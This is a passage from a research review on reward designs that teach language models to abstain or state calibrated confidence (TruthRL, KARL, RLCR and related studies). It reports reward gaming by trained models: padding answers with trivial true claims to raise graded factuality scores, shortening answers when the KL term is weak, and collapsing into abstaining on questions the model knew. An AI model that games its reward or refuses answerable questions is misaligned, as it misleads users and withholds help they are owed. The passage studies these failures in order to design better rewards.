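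| Response | Reward (1/0) | Advantage | Reward (+1/0/−1) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | +1.73 | +1 | +1.51 |
| Wrong (both) | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | +0.30 |

Under the 1/0 reward, the group mean is 0.25, so the abstention scores below average and training makes it rarer, just as it does a wrong answer. Abstention can never score above the group mean under this reward, because no response scores lower. Under the three-way reward, the mean is −0.25, so the abstention scores above average.

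The three-way reward doesn't always favour abstention. With two right answers, one wrong one and one abstention, the mean reward would be +0.25, and the abstention would score below it. Abstaining beats the average only when wrong answers outnumber right ones, the same 50% threshold as in a test that deducts one point per wrong answer. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried raising the advantage of abstaining on hard questions and lowering it on easy ones. In a single training run, this beat the plain three-way reward on 17 of 31 sets of questions, which is little better than chance.

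### TruthRL

Wei, Yang and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, ran the best-known test of the three-way reward in *TruthRL* (2025), which the machine learning conference ICML accepted in 2026. They trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, then tested them on CRAG and three other sets: NaturalQuestions, which consists of real Google queries, and HotpotQA and MuSiQue, whose questions each require several facts. They ran every test with and without retrieved documents in the input. Llama 3.3 70B graded the answers.

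These are the average results for Llama 3.1 8B across the four sets. The questions not accounted for are abstentions.

| Training | With documents: right | With documents: wrong | From memory: right | From memory: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 32.1% | 53.1% |
| Fine-tuning on true answers | 41.1% | 58.9% | 24.8% | 75.2% |
| R-Tuning | 40.1% | 48.8% | 19.9% | 33.5% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 36.7% | 63.3% |
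| TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 31.0% | 20.5% |

Wei and colleagues describe the gain over the right-or-wrong reward as a 28.9% reduction in hallucinations, which is the difference in percentage points between 47.7% and 18.8%. The relative reduction was 61%. Accuracy also fell, by 7.8 points, so the trade is worthwhile if the harm of a wrong answer is more than about a quarter of the benefit of a right one. The right-or-wrong reward in this comparison was +1 and −1, which has the same effect as 1 and 0 because GRPO depends only on differences within a group.

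The TruthRL model abstained mostly on questions it couldn't answer. On CRAG questions that almost no version got right, it abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong the other 15.5%. Models trained only for accuracy answered nearly all of them wrongly. On questions that offer two candidates, such as which of two things is larger, the TruthRL model improved mostly by answering more of them correctly. It got 69% right, up from about 50% for the untrained model, and abstained on only 15%.

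More elaborate rewards didn't help. In one variant, Wei and colleagues gave a full point for abstaining on questions the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. Errors stayed at 19% and accuracy dropped slightly. Adding a reward for the quality of the reasoning made no useful difference to the answers.

Grading fresh answers throughout training mattered much more. When the researchers instead used DPO, which trains on a fixed collection of better and worse answers, the model still got 51% of questions wrong. Renewing the collection after each round lowered this to 32% in the third round, but it rose to 43% in the fourth.

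The reward worked on models from 3 billion to 32 billion parameters, but it helped the largest model least. On CRAG with documents, errors fell from 45% to 22% for Llama 3.2 3B and from 27% to 18% for Qwen2.5 32B. Nearly all the other results in this section come from open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so they are weak evidence of how much the same training would improve the largest current systems.

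### Better abstentions or better answers

A model can make fewer errors by abstaining at the right moments or by answering better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*. They withheld the untrained model's least confident answers until it answered as many questions as TruthRL, then checked how many of the withheld answers were wrong.

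The result depended on the measure of confidence. With the probability the model gave to its own words, 59% of the withheld answers were wrong. With a better measure, which samples several answers and checks how much their meanings differ, the figure was 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for TruthRL. TruthRL was therefore no better at choosing when to abstain than a good filter outside the model, and its remaining advantage came from answering more questions correctly.

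Zhang, Wang and colleagues then trained models for accuracy alone and added a filter that estimates confidence from the model's internal activations. When the filtered models answered the same share of questions as TruthRL models, their error rate on those answers was 1.5 percentage points lower. They had the lower error rate in only 17 of 27 comparisons, so the two methods perform similarly on errors. The filter's main advantage is that a developer can change how often the model answers at any time by adjusting a threshold. TruthRL's answer rate hardly changed even when the researchers retrained the model with different rewards for abstaining.

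### Making a model more or less cautious

Other researchers have used the reward to greatly change how cautious a model is. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) presents a method called Reinforced Hesitation, which uses the scoring rule for tests as the reward, with the penalty *L* for a wrong answer written as λ.

The first experiment trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles in which some people always tell the truth and others always lie. Without a penalty for wrong answers, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With penalties of 1 to 5, errors fell below 2%, and the model abstained on 5–10% of the easier puzzles and 60–95% of the harder ones. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on everything.

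On hard mathematics problems, a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, gave 11.4% wrong answers when trained without a penalty and 6.25% with a penalty of 1, while right answers fell only from 88.6% to 87.6%. With a penalty of 10, errors fell to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34% of the problems and got only 63% right. Compared with the model trained on a penalty of 1, it lost about seven right answers for every error it avoided, so it is the better choice only where avoiding one error matters more than getting seven right answers.

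Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model to follow whatever penalty the prompt stated. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. Developers who want several levels of caution therefore need to train several models, as they do with HALT.

The separate models can also work in sequence, with the most cautious one answering first and passing any problem it declines to the next. On the mathematics problems, a sequence of four models got 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, almost the same as the model with a penalty of 1 achieved alone.

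*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varied the reward for abstaining while keeping the penalty for a wrong answer at 1. The questions came from Indian medical entrance exams and had four possible answers plus an added "I don't know". If *r* is the reward for abstaining, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above (1 + *r*)/2. The table shows this threshold next to the results.

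| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite 2B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen3 4B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| +0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

The thresholds explain much of this pattern. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so at −0.5 a model has nothing to gain by abstaining. Before training, Granite answered about 45% of the questions correctly, which is below the 50% threshold at a reward of 0. It would therefore score better by abstaining on everything than by answering everything, and it came close to abstaining on everything. Qwen, which started at about 65%, remained selective. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of about ten points could be chance, but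 the shift from no abstention to constant abstention is too large to be chance.

Reward alone did not teach Granite to abstain on open-ended mathematics. The untrained model abstained on only 0.03% of problems, and GRPO can only reinforce responses that appear in the groups it samples. So before reward training, Jha and colleagues fine-tuned the model on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". After reward training, the model answered 35% of problems correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 39%.

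The paper reports that teaching abstention halved the untrained model's errors and lowered its accuracy by about 10 points. But the model that had only the reward training got 66% of questions right and 34% wrong. Compared with that model, teaching abstention gave 31 fewer right answers and 8 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions.

### KARL: rewarding abstention only when no sample is right

The three-way reward gives abstention the same score whether or not the model could have answered. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the group of sampled answers to judge whether it could. If at least one answer is right, the model evidently can answer the question, so a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or an abstention loses 1. If none is right, an abstention earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1. In the earlier example with four answers, KARL would penalise the abstention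 as heavily as each of the two wrong answers.

This is a lenient test of knowledge. A model that gets a question right only one time in ten has a 57% chance of producing at least one right answer in a group of eight. When it does, KARL discourages it from abstaining, even though nine in ten of its answers are wrong. Training is meant to make the model usually answer the question correctly.

Training has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, which raises accuracy, and the other half use KARL's reward, which preserves some abstention. In the second, all questions use KARL's reward. Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 19,200 NaturalQuestions examples and also tested it on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions it hadn't trained on.

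| Reward | NaturalQuestions: right | NaturalQuestions: wrong | BioASQ: right | BioASQ: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.7% | 55.3% | 55.8% | 43.9% |
| Right-or-wrong | 56.3% | 43.7% | 66.0% | 34.0% |
| Three-way, as in TruthRL | 34.9% | 11.5% | 39.0% | 4.0% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 57.7% | 9.5% |

KARL gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the untrained model. Compared with the three-way reward, it gave more of both. If a right answer earns one point, KARL is preferable to the three-way reward on NaturalQuestions only when a wrong answer loses less than 1.5 points. On BioASQ, where the three-way reward led the model to abstain on 57% of the questions, KARL is preferable until a wrong answer loses about 3.4 points.

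The mixture in the first stage is essential. When that stage used only right-or-wrong rewards, the model stopped abstaining entirely. The second stage couldn't restore abstention because no abstentions appeared in the groups. With only KARL's reward throughout, accuracy on NaturalQuestions fell to 36%.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *REIN*, apply the same group test to mathematics and common-sense reasoning. Their models usually beat TruthRL on the questions they answered, but they also learned to review their reasoning before answering, so the reward may not explain all of the improvement.

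### Collapse into constant abstention

When every response in a group is "I don't know", all the rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from that question, even if it could have answered it. If this happens on all questions, the reward no longer changes the model.

Gao and colleagues found that the three-way reward can push a model towards abstaining on every question early in training. Most groups that mix abstentions with answers contain only wrong answers. Abstention always has a positive advantage in those groups, so the model learns to abstain before it learns to answer better. With a batch size of 64, the smallest they tested, Llama 3.1 8B soon abstained on every question.

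A bad grader can also make a model abstain too often. Wei and colleagues tried replacing their language-model grader with a program that accepted only exact matches to the reference text. The program rejected many correct answers because they were worded differently, and the model learned to abstain on about 96% of CRAG questions.

The KL term might seem to protect against collapse by pulling the model back towards its starting point, where it still answered. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, prove that this pull can fade along with the reward signal. Let *p* be the probability that the model answers instead of abstaining, and let *v* be its log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If an answer would be right with probability *q*, its expected reward is *m* = *q* − λ(1 − *q*). In their simplified model, training pushes *v* with a force of

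*p*(1 − *p*) × [*m* − β(*v* − *v*₀)]

where *v*₀ is the starting value of *v* and β is the strength of the KL term. The first part of the bracket is the push from the reward, and the second is the pull back towards the start. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) multiplies both. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but only about 0.0001 when it answers once in 10,000 times. The pull back is then far too weak to restore answering within a normal training run.

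For a question the model knows well, *m* is positive, so the reward favours answering. If each question had its own value of *v*, training would lead to roughly the right decision on every one. But a language model uses the same weights for all questions, so training it to abstain on hard questions can also lower *p* on easy ones. Collapse in this mathematical model also requires that answering everything would lose points on average. As the language model abstains more, its average reward rises from below zero towards zero, so the training curve looks like progress.

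Che and colleagues reproduced the collapse in Qwen2.5 models, using a mix of questions on which answering everything lost points. The first token of each response had to mark it as an answer or a refusal, so they could measure *p* exactly. On 500 questions that the 1.5-billion-parameter model knew well, the median *p* fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time.

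In a control experiment without the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000, which confirms that the hard questions had lowered results on the easy ones. A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps, but it began answering again after more than 6,000 steps. That was a single run, so it doesn't establish how often models recover. In the logic-puzzle experiments, a model with a penalty of 10 recovered much sooner, abstaining on 97% of the easier puzzles at step 80 and about 10% by step 300.

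GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also cancel out the size of the penalty. If a group of *G* responses contains one answer and the rest are abstentions, the answer's advantage is √(*G* − 1) if it is right and −√(*G* − 1) if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. A penalty of 9 then works like a penalty of 1, and the threshold drops from 90% to 50%. This may help explain why changing the reward barely affected TruthRL's answer rate. Mohamadi and colleagues used a version of GRPO without this division for their logic puzzles, and the penalty had a large effect.

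Che and colleagues' proposed fix is to take abstention out of training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and the developer withholds low-confidence answers only when people use the model. The reward, of a kind explained in the next section, scores both correctness and accurate confidence. With the smaller model, the share of answers that passed the confidence threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 98%, with 94% accuracy. The researchers read confidence from the models' internal activations, so they haven't shown that the fix works with confidence stated in words. For models that search, *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) keeps abstention in training but adjusts the reward for abstaining to counter collapse.

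TruthRL's models didn't collapse. Che and colleagues suggest that answering all of its training questions may not have lost points, especially with retrieved documents. The published results partly support this. The right-or-wrong version of Llama answered 60% of CRAG questions correctly with documents, but only 43% without them. Answering everything at 43% would have lost points on average. TruthRL still answered more than half of the questions without documents, so an average loss makes collapse possible but doesn't guarantee it.

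### Checking long answers against documents

Grading a long answer requires evidence and a rule for answers that mix true and false claims. Chen and colleagues devised a method called binary retrieval-augmented reward. They took requests from real chatbot conversations and, before training, collected up to ten web pages for each. When the model writes an answer, a search program picks the eight most relevant passages from those pages, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, checks the answer for contradictions with them. The reward is 1 if it finds none and 0 otherwise.

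"I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it also receives a reward of 1. The KL term keeps the model from saying as little as possible. When Chen and colleagues made that term too weak, the model avoided errors by writing very short answers.

They compared this reward with VeriScore, which, like FActScore, grades an answer by the share of its claims that are supported. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. The last column gives the model's score on AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges the overall quality of answers to everyday requests.

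| Training | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Fine-tuning on the most factual answers | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| Graded reward (VeriScore) | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

The all-or-nothing reward cut the rate of false claims in long answers by 39.3%. The graded reward, VeriScore, cut it almost as much but made the answers much worse overall. A model can raise a graded score by adding claims that are true but useless. For example, an answer with nine true claims and one false one scores 0.90, and adding ten trivial true claims raises the score to 0.95 without correcting the error. Under the all-or-nothing reward, the answer scores 0 until the false claim is removed. The models trained on VeriScore learned to write in vague generalities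 and add irrelevant facts.

The successful reward was based on the whole answer at once and gave no partial credit. Neither feature was enough by itself. When Chen and colleagues turned VeriScore into a pass or fail, the quality of the answers still suffered because the method remained sensitive to their style. When the checker rated whole answers from 0 to 10, the model learned to write in the style that got higher ratings.

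In biographies, the model cut its claims from 30.0 to 13.6 per answer, while correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the claims it dropped were false. On PopQA, a set of short questions about mostly obscure subjects, it abstained on 55% of the questions. Wrong answers fell from 71% to 27%, while right answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. However, the reward does not penalize a false claim unless a retrieved passage contradicts it.

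Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, used a stricter all-or-nothing reward that required every claim to be supported by documents that the grader could read but the model could not. They also subtracted up to 0.2 points for answers with little information, to discourage the model from writing less.

Training helped Qwen3-4B more where fewer of its claims were supported to begin with. In biographies, it raised the share of supported claims from 29% to 76% when the model summarised its reasoning for the grader. Claims per answer fell from 16.6 to 8.0, but supported claims rose from about 5 to 6. On LongFact's broader topics, about 90% of claims were supported before training. Training raised that to 97%, but removed about six supported claims per answer along with two unsupported ones.

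## Training models to state their confidence

When a model abstains, it avoids possible errors, but the reader also loses its best guess. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, give the example of a doctor who consults a model about a diagnosis. The doctor learns nothing if the model abstains, but if it names condition A with 60% confidence and mentions B and C as possibilities, the doctor can test for A first and keep the others in mind.

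A stated probability also lets readers apply their own confidence threshold, whereas abstention training usually sets one threshold for everybody. A reader who needs at least 50% confidence can use an answer stated at 60%, while a reader who needs 75% should look for a better source.

Models already hedge without special training, but their hedges don't reliably show which answers are wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75% of wrong answers had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for unhedged answers.

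### The Brier score

To train a model to state accurate probabilities, developers need a score that is best when the model is honest about its chances. Glenn Brier proposed one in 1950 for weather forecasts. If *q* is the stated probability and *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the Brier score is

(*q* − *c*)²

Lower is better. An answer with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. If the answer's true chance of being right is *p*, the average score is

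*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The model's stated confidence affects only the last term, which is zero when *q* equals *p*. Overstating or understating confidence therefore worsens the average score.

However, a model trained with the Brier score as its reward could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence in it.

### RLCR: a reward for being right and for knowing it

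Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, remove this flaw by adding a point for a right answer. Their method, developed at MIT, is called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The reward is

*c* − (*q* − *c*)²

which averages *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². The table shows what a model earns for an answer with a 30% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
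|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | −0.40 |

If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, the model gets the highest average reward by stating 30% confidence. When the stated confidence matches the probability *p* that the answer is right, the average reward is *p*², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets no reward.

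The logarithmic score also favours honesty, but it would not work here because it penalises confident errors without limit. If it replaced the Brier score in this reward, the honest 30% answer would earn −0.31 on average, and the deliberately wrong one would still earn 0. Damani and colleagues prove that their result holds for the Brier score and for similar scores with bounded penalties.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence figure. The training set had 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. A third of the questions were missing one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer, and another third were missing both.

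To measure calibration error, the researchers sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gaps between confidence and accuracy. The new tasks in the table are six other sets of questions on trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | New tasks: accuracy | New tasks: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
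| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, plus a second model that rates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. MIT EECS's April 2026 article *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* says it reduced calibration error by up to 90%. That matches the drop from 0.37 to 0.03 on HotpotQA, but on new tasks the error fell by only a little more than half. The article also quotes Puri as saying that ordinary reinforcement learning "actively hurts" calibration. Ordinary reinforcement learning did raise the error from 0.40 to 0.46 on new tasks, but it lowered the error from 0.53 to 0.37 on HotpotQA.

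A second experiment, with 15,000 mathematics problems, gave similar results. The model trained with RLCR got 72.7% of problems right, compared with 72.9% for the one trained with the right-or-wrong reward, and had a calibration error of 0.10 instead of 0.26. Using a second model to rate confidence gave equally good calibration in this experiment and distinguished right answers from wrong ones better, but it requires training and running another large model.

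Writing out an analysis of uncertainty makes answers longer. On HotpotQA, RLCR's answers averaged 249 tokens, compared with 92 for the model trained only on whether its answers were correct. Without the analysis, RLCR's answers averaged 113 tokens and its calibration error was 0.09. Asking the other model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

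### Hedging everything

A model can be perfectly calibrated without helping readers decide which of its answers to trust. Suppose half of its answers have a 90% chance of being right and the other half have a 30% chance. If it states 60% every time, its calibration error is zero, because 60% of its answers are right. A model that states 90% for the first half and 30% for the second also has a calibration error of zero, but it shows readers which answers are more likely to be right.

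The Brier score does distinguish the two models, averaging 0.24 for the first and 0.15 for the second, so RLCR's reward discourages blanket hedging. On HotpotQA, RLCR answered 62.1% of questions correctly, so stating 62% confidence every time would have scored 0.24. RLCR scored 0.21, and the ordinary model 0.37. Most of the improvement therefore came from lowering confidence to the right overall level, and a smaller part from telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

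The model trained with RLCR was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one about 69% of the time on HotpotQA and 68% of the time on new tasks (chance is 50%). When it answered the same question several times on new tasks, it also sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers, so that their probabilities added up to more than 100%.

### Letting the user set the risk

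Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, arrived at the same reward while pursuing a different goal, a model that answers only when its chance of being right is above a threshold *t* chosen by the user. They first put *t* in the prompt and set the penalty for wrong answers to match, but the model abstained about equally often at every threshold.

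They then had the model answer every question and state a probability *q*, and withheld the answer afterwards if *q* was below *t*. For a given *t*, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2*t* − 1, which keeps the threshold at *t*. During training nobody knows which *t* a user will choose, so the reward is the average over all values from 0 to 1. The model's answer gets through for a share *q* of those values, and abstention earns *q* − *q*² in total over the rest. Adding the two gives

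2*q* − *q*² for a right answer, and −*q*² for a wrong one

which is RLCR's reward written differently. Training on the Brier score therefore prepares a model for users with any tolerance for error, as long as all thresholds are equally likely.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. When it answered every problem, it got 40% right, compared with 36% for a version trained only on whether its answers were right. Withholding answers below a confidence threshold raised its ratio of right to wrong answers 2.2-fold, averaged over all thresholds. The increase was 1.2-fold for GPT-5, which the researchers simply asked for its confidence.

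This is the basis for the paper's claim that a small model can surpass the largest ones, but the claim is only about how much the models improved. GPT-5 got 68% of the problems right before withholding any answers. After withholding, it still gave about 2.6 right answers for every wrong one, while the small model gave about 1.5.

The skill transferred only partly from mathematics to facts. On SimpleQA, the chance that the model gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 56% to 70% after training. Its calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46, about level with Gemini 2.5 Pro but far above GPT-5's 0.10. The small model answered only 6% of the questions correctly, so even after training its confidence was much too high.

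He, He and colleagues showed in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (October 2026) that putting the threshold in the prompt had failed largely because GRPO's division by the standard deviation hid the size of the penalty. They removed the division and gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds, where very large penalties would otherwise have made training unstable.

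With these changes, a single 4-billion-parameter model did follow the prompt. As the requested accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, abstentions rose from about 19% to 49% of questions, and accuracy on attempted questions rose from 68% to 81%, nine points short of the 90% target. This result shows that one model can work at different levels of caution, whereas the experiments of Mohamadi and colleagues had suggested that each level needs its own model.

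It missed the requested accuracy by much more on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, where a 30-billion-parameter model fell short by 37 points on average. That is roughly the gap one would expect if the model's answers were no more accurate at high targets than at low ones. RLCR did equally badly. The training data consisted of mathematics problems and questions with supporting text, neither of which requires a model to judge how well it remembers an obscure fact.

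### Flagging single claims

Wu and colleagues also trained a model to divide its solution into steps and give each one a confidence figure and a short explanation of any doubt. This shows the reader which parts of a long answer to check, which a single probability for the whole answer doesn't do. An interface can then highlight the steps whose confidence is below the user's threshold.

The training data showed only whether the final answer was right, so the researchers had to combine the model's confidence in each step into one figure. If they multiply the step figures, the model can give a wrong solution a suitably low total without singling out the wrong step. For example, ten steps at 80% each give a product of 11%, although every step looks fairly safe. Taking the lowest figure instead pushes the model to give a low figure to the step most likely to be wrong.

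The second method worked better. On BeyondAIME, a correct step had higher confidence than an incorrect one 79% of the time, compared with 74% for multiplication and 62% before training. GPT-5 judged whether the steps were correct, so these figures also depend on its accuracy. The steps' confidence was still much too high, with a calibration error of 0.26. The highlights are therefore more useful for choosing which steps to check first than for choosing which to skip.

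### Long answers judged by their readers

Band and colleagues took another approach to long answers, defining a text as linguistically calibrated if its readers can make well-calibrated forecasts about related questions. By this standard, a hedge, whether a number or a phrase such as "I am fairly sure", is good if it leads readers to the right degree of belief.

Training Llama 2 7B to write such texts took two stages:

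1. The model wrote many paragraphs on the same topic, and a larger model merged them into one, with confidence based on how often each claim appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs named the band Alt-J and 5% named Blur, the summary would present Alt-J as very likely and Blur as a remote possibility. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on these summaries.
2. Llama wrote new paragraphs, and another model, acting as the reader, used each one to assign probabilities to possible answers to a trivia question. Llama's reward was the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer.

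The logarithm is safe here because the reward depends on the probability the reader assigns to the true answer, not on whether Llama's own answer was right. A deliberately wrong paragraph would lead the reader to assign the true answer a low probability, so it would earn a very low reward.

The resulting model helped readers make much better-calibrated forecasts than a version trained only to be factual, with accuracy as good or better. This held for human readers on trivia, for simulated readers on science and biomedical questions, and for individual claims in biographies, a task the model had not trained on. Asked about the Formula One designer Rory Byrne, for example, it stated 75% confidence that he had been chief designer for teams such as Ferrari and McLaren. Part of its higher accuracy on biographies came from making vaguer claims, which are easier to get right. The readers were told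 to ignore what they already knew, so the results apply best to people who depend on the model for their information.

### How readers respond to doubt

A model's internal probabilities can distinguish right answers from wrong ones fairly well even when its text sounds equally confident about all of them. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured this gap with 301 participants and three older models. The participants read a model's answer and explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The models' internal probabilities ranked a right answer above a wrong one 75–78% of the time. The participants' estimates did so only 59–60% of the time, because the explanations conveyed little of the models' uncertainty.

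Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at judging answers. When the researchers varied the length, participants who read long explanations ranked answers correctly 54% of the time, compared with 57% for those who saw only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". Long explanations can therefore lead people to trust a model more than its accuracy justifies.

The researchers also varied the wording between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure", then selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In those cases, participants' estimates of the model's accuracy were closer to the true figure and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. The questions were too hard for most participants, and they had no other source to consult.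 When they rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions.

Hedges helped more when people could check the answers. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. Most saw answers from a fictional AI search engine designed to be wrong on half of the questions. In two groups, a randomly chosen half of the answers began with a hedge. The table shows how often participants' final answers were right.

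| What participants saw | Overall | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 64% | 89% | 33% |
| Some with "It's not clear, but…" | 68% | 89% | 40% |
| Some with "I'm not sure, but…" | 73% | 90% | 48% |
| No AI answers | 74% | 78% | 65% |

First-person hedges reduced people's reliance on wrong answers without lowering their accuracy when the AI was right. Impersonal hedges had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance. But on questions the AI got wrong, even people who saw first-person hedges did much worse than people who had no AI answers.

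The random hedges didn't indicate which answers were wrong, so they seem to have worked partly by making people more careful in general. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people in the first-person group were right 44% of the time, compared with 33% in the group that never saw hedges. Well-calibrated hedges might help more, since they would direct that care to the doubtful answers.

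The first-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system: the average rating fell from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5. One participant found it too non-committal to trust. Companies may therefore hesitate to add such hedges, even if they lead to better decisions.

### Words or numbers

People interpret the same probability words differently. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) lists survey medians of 90% for "highly likely", 70% for "likely" and 10% for "improbable". But in one older study cited by *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), the middle half of readings for "likely" ran from 55% to 85%. If a decision requires 75% confidence, a reader who takes "likely" to mean 85% would act on the answer, while one who takes it to mean 55% would reject it.

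*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that language models also read the same confidence phrase as a higher probability when it accompanies a statement they already rate as true, and that this effect is much larger in models than in people. This bias is a risk for methods such as linguistic calibration, in which a model stands in for the reader during training. Band and colleagues checked their trivia results with human readers and found close agreement, but a new model or subject would need a new check.

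Numbers avoid the ambiguity of words, but only if the model has learned to use them. Without this training, models tend to state very high confidence whatever the quality of their reasoning, averaging 94% in one study cited by *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026). Even the version of RLCR that He and colleagues tested used only multiples of 10%, so a user couldn't tell answers at 92% from those at 97%. Kim and colleagues note that people often misread numerical probabilities and find verbal ones more intuitive. A model could give both, as in "likely, about 70%", so that users know what "likely" means.

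## Why trained models still guess, and what abstention costs

A model that answers only when its confidence is above a set threshold will withhold some correct answers, even if its confidence is perfectly calibrated. Developers have several reasons to keep the threshold low.

### The price of a threshold

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model faces 100 questions. It has a 95% chance of being right on each of the first 20, 75% on the next 20, and 55%, 35% and 15% on the remaining three groups of 20. The table shows the expected results if the model answers every question, only those on which its confidence is above 50%, or only those on which it is above 90%. A right answer adds one point to the score and a wrong answer subtracts *L* points.

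| Confidence threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Needless abstentions | Score at *L* = 1 | Score at *L* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 45 | 0 | 0 | 10 | −350 |
| 50% | 45 | 15 | 40 | 10 | 30 | −90 |
| 90% | 19 | 1 | 80 | 36 | 18 | 10 |

The first 40 abstentions avoid 30 wrong answers and lose 10 right ones. The next 40 avoid only 14 wrong answers and lose 26 right ones. A user who can easily recover from a mistake would do best with the 50% threshold, while someone checking drug doses might accept the 90% one.

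Real models do worse than this because their confidence is imperfect. A model may be overconfident but still rank its answers correctly from most to least likely to be right. If this model's confidence were 20 percentage points too high, a 50% threshold would let it answer the questions it had a 35% chance of getting right, and it would get 52 right and 28 wrong. The developer could correct this by raising the threshold to 70%.

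No abstention threshold can correct a poor ranking of answers by confidence. If the model chose its 40 abstentions at random, it would lose 22 right answers and avoid only 18 wrong ones. At *L* = 1 it would score 6, less than it gets by answering everything.

### Tests that give abstention no credit

Adding abstention to a model usually lowers its benchmark scores. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten benchmarks used by popular leaderboards in mid-2025, including GPQA (graduate-level science), SWE-bench (software repair) and Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know". Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, which was above 70% for most models, but its main measure is accuracy.

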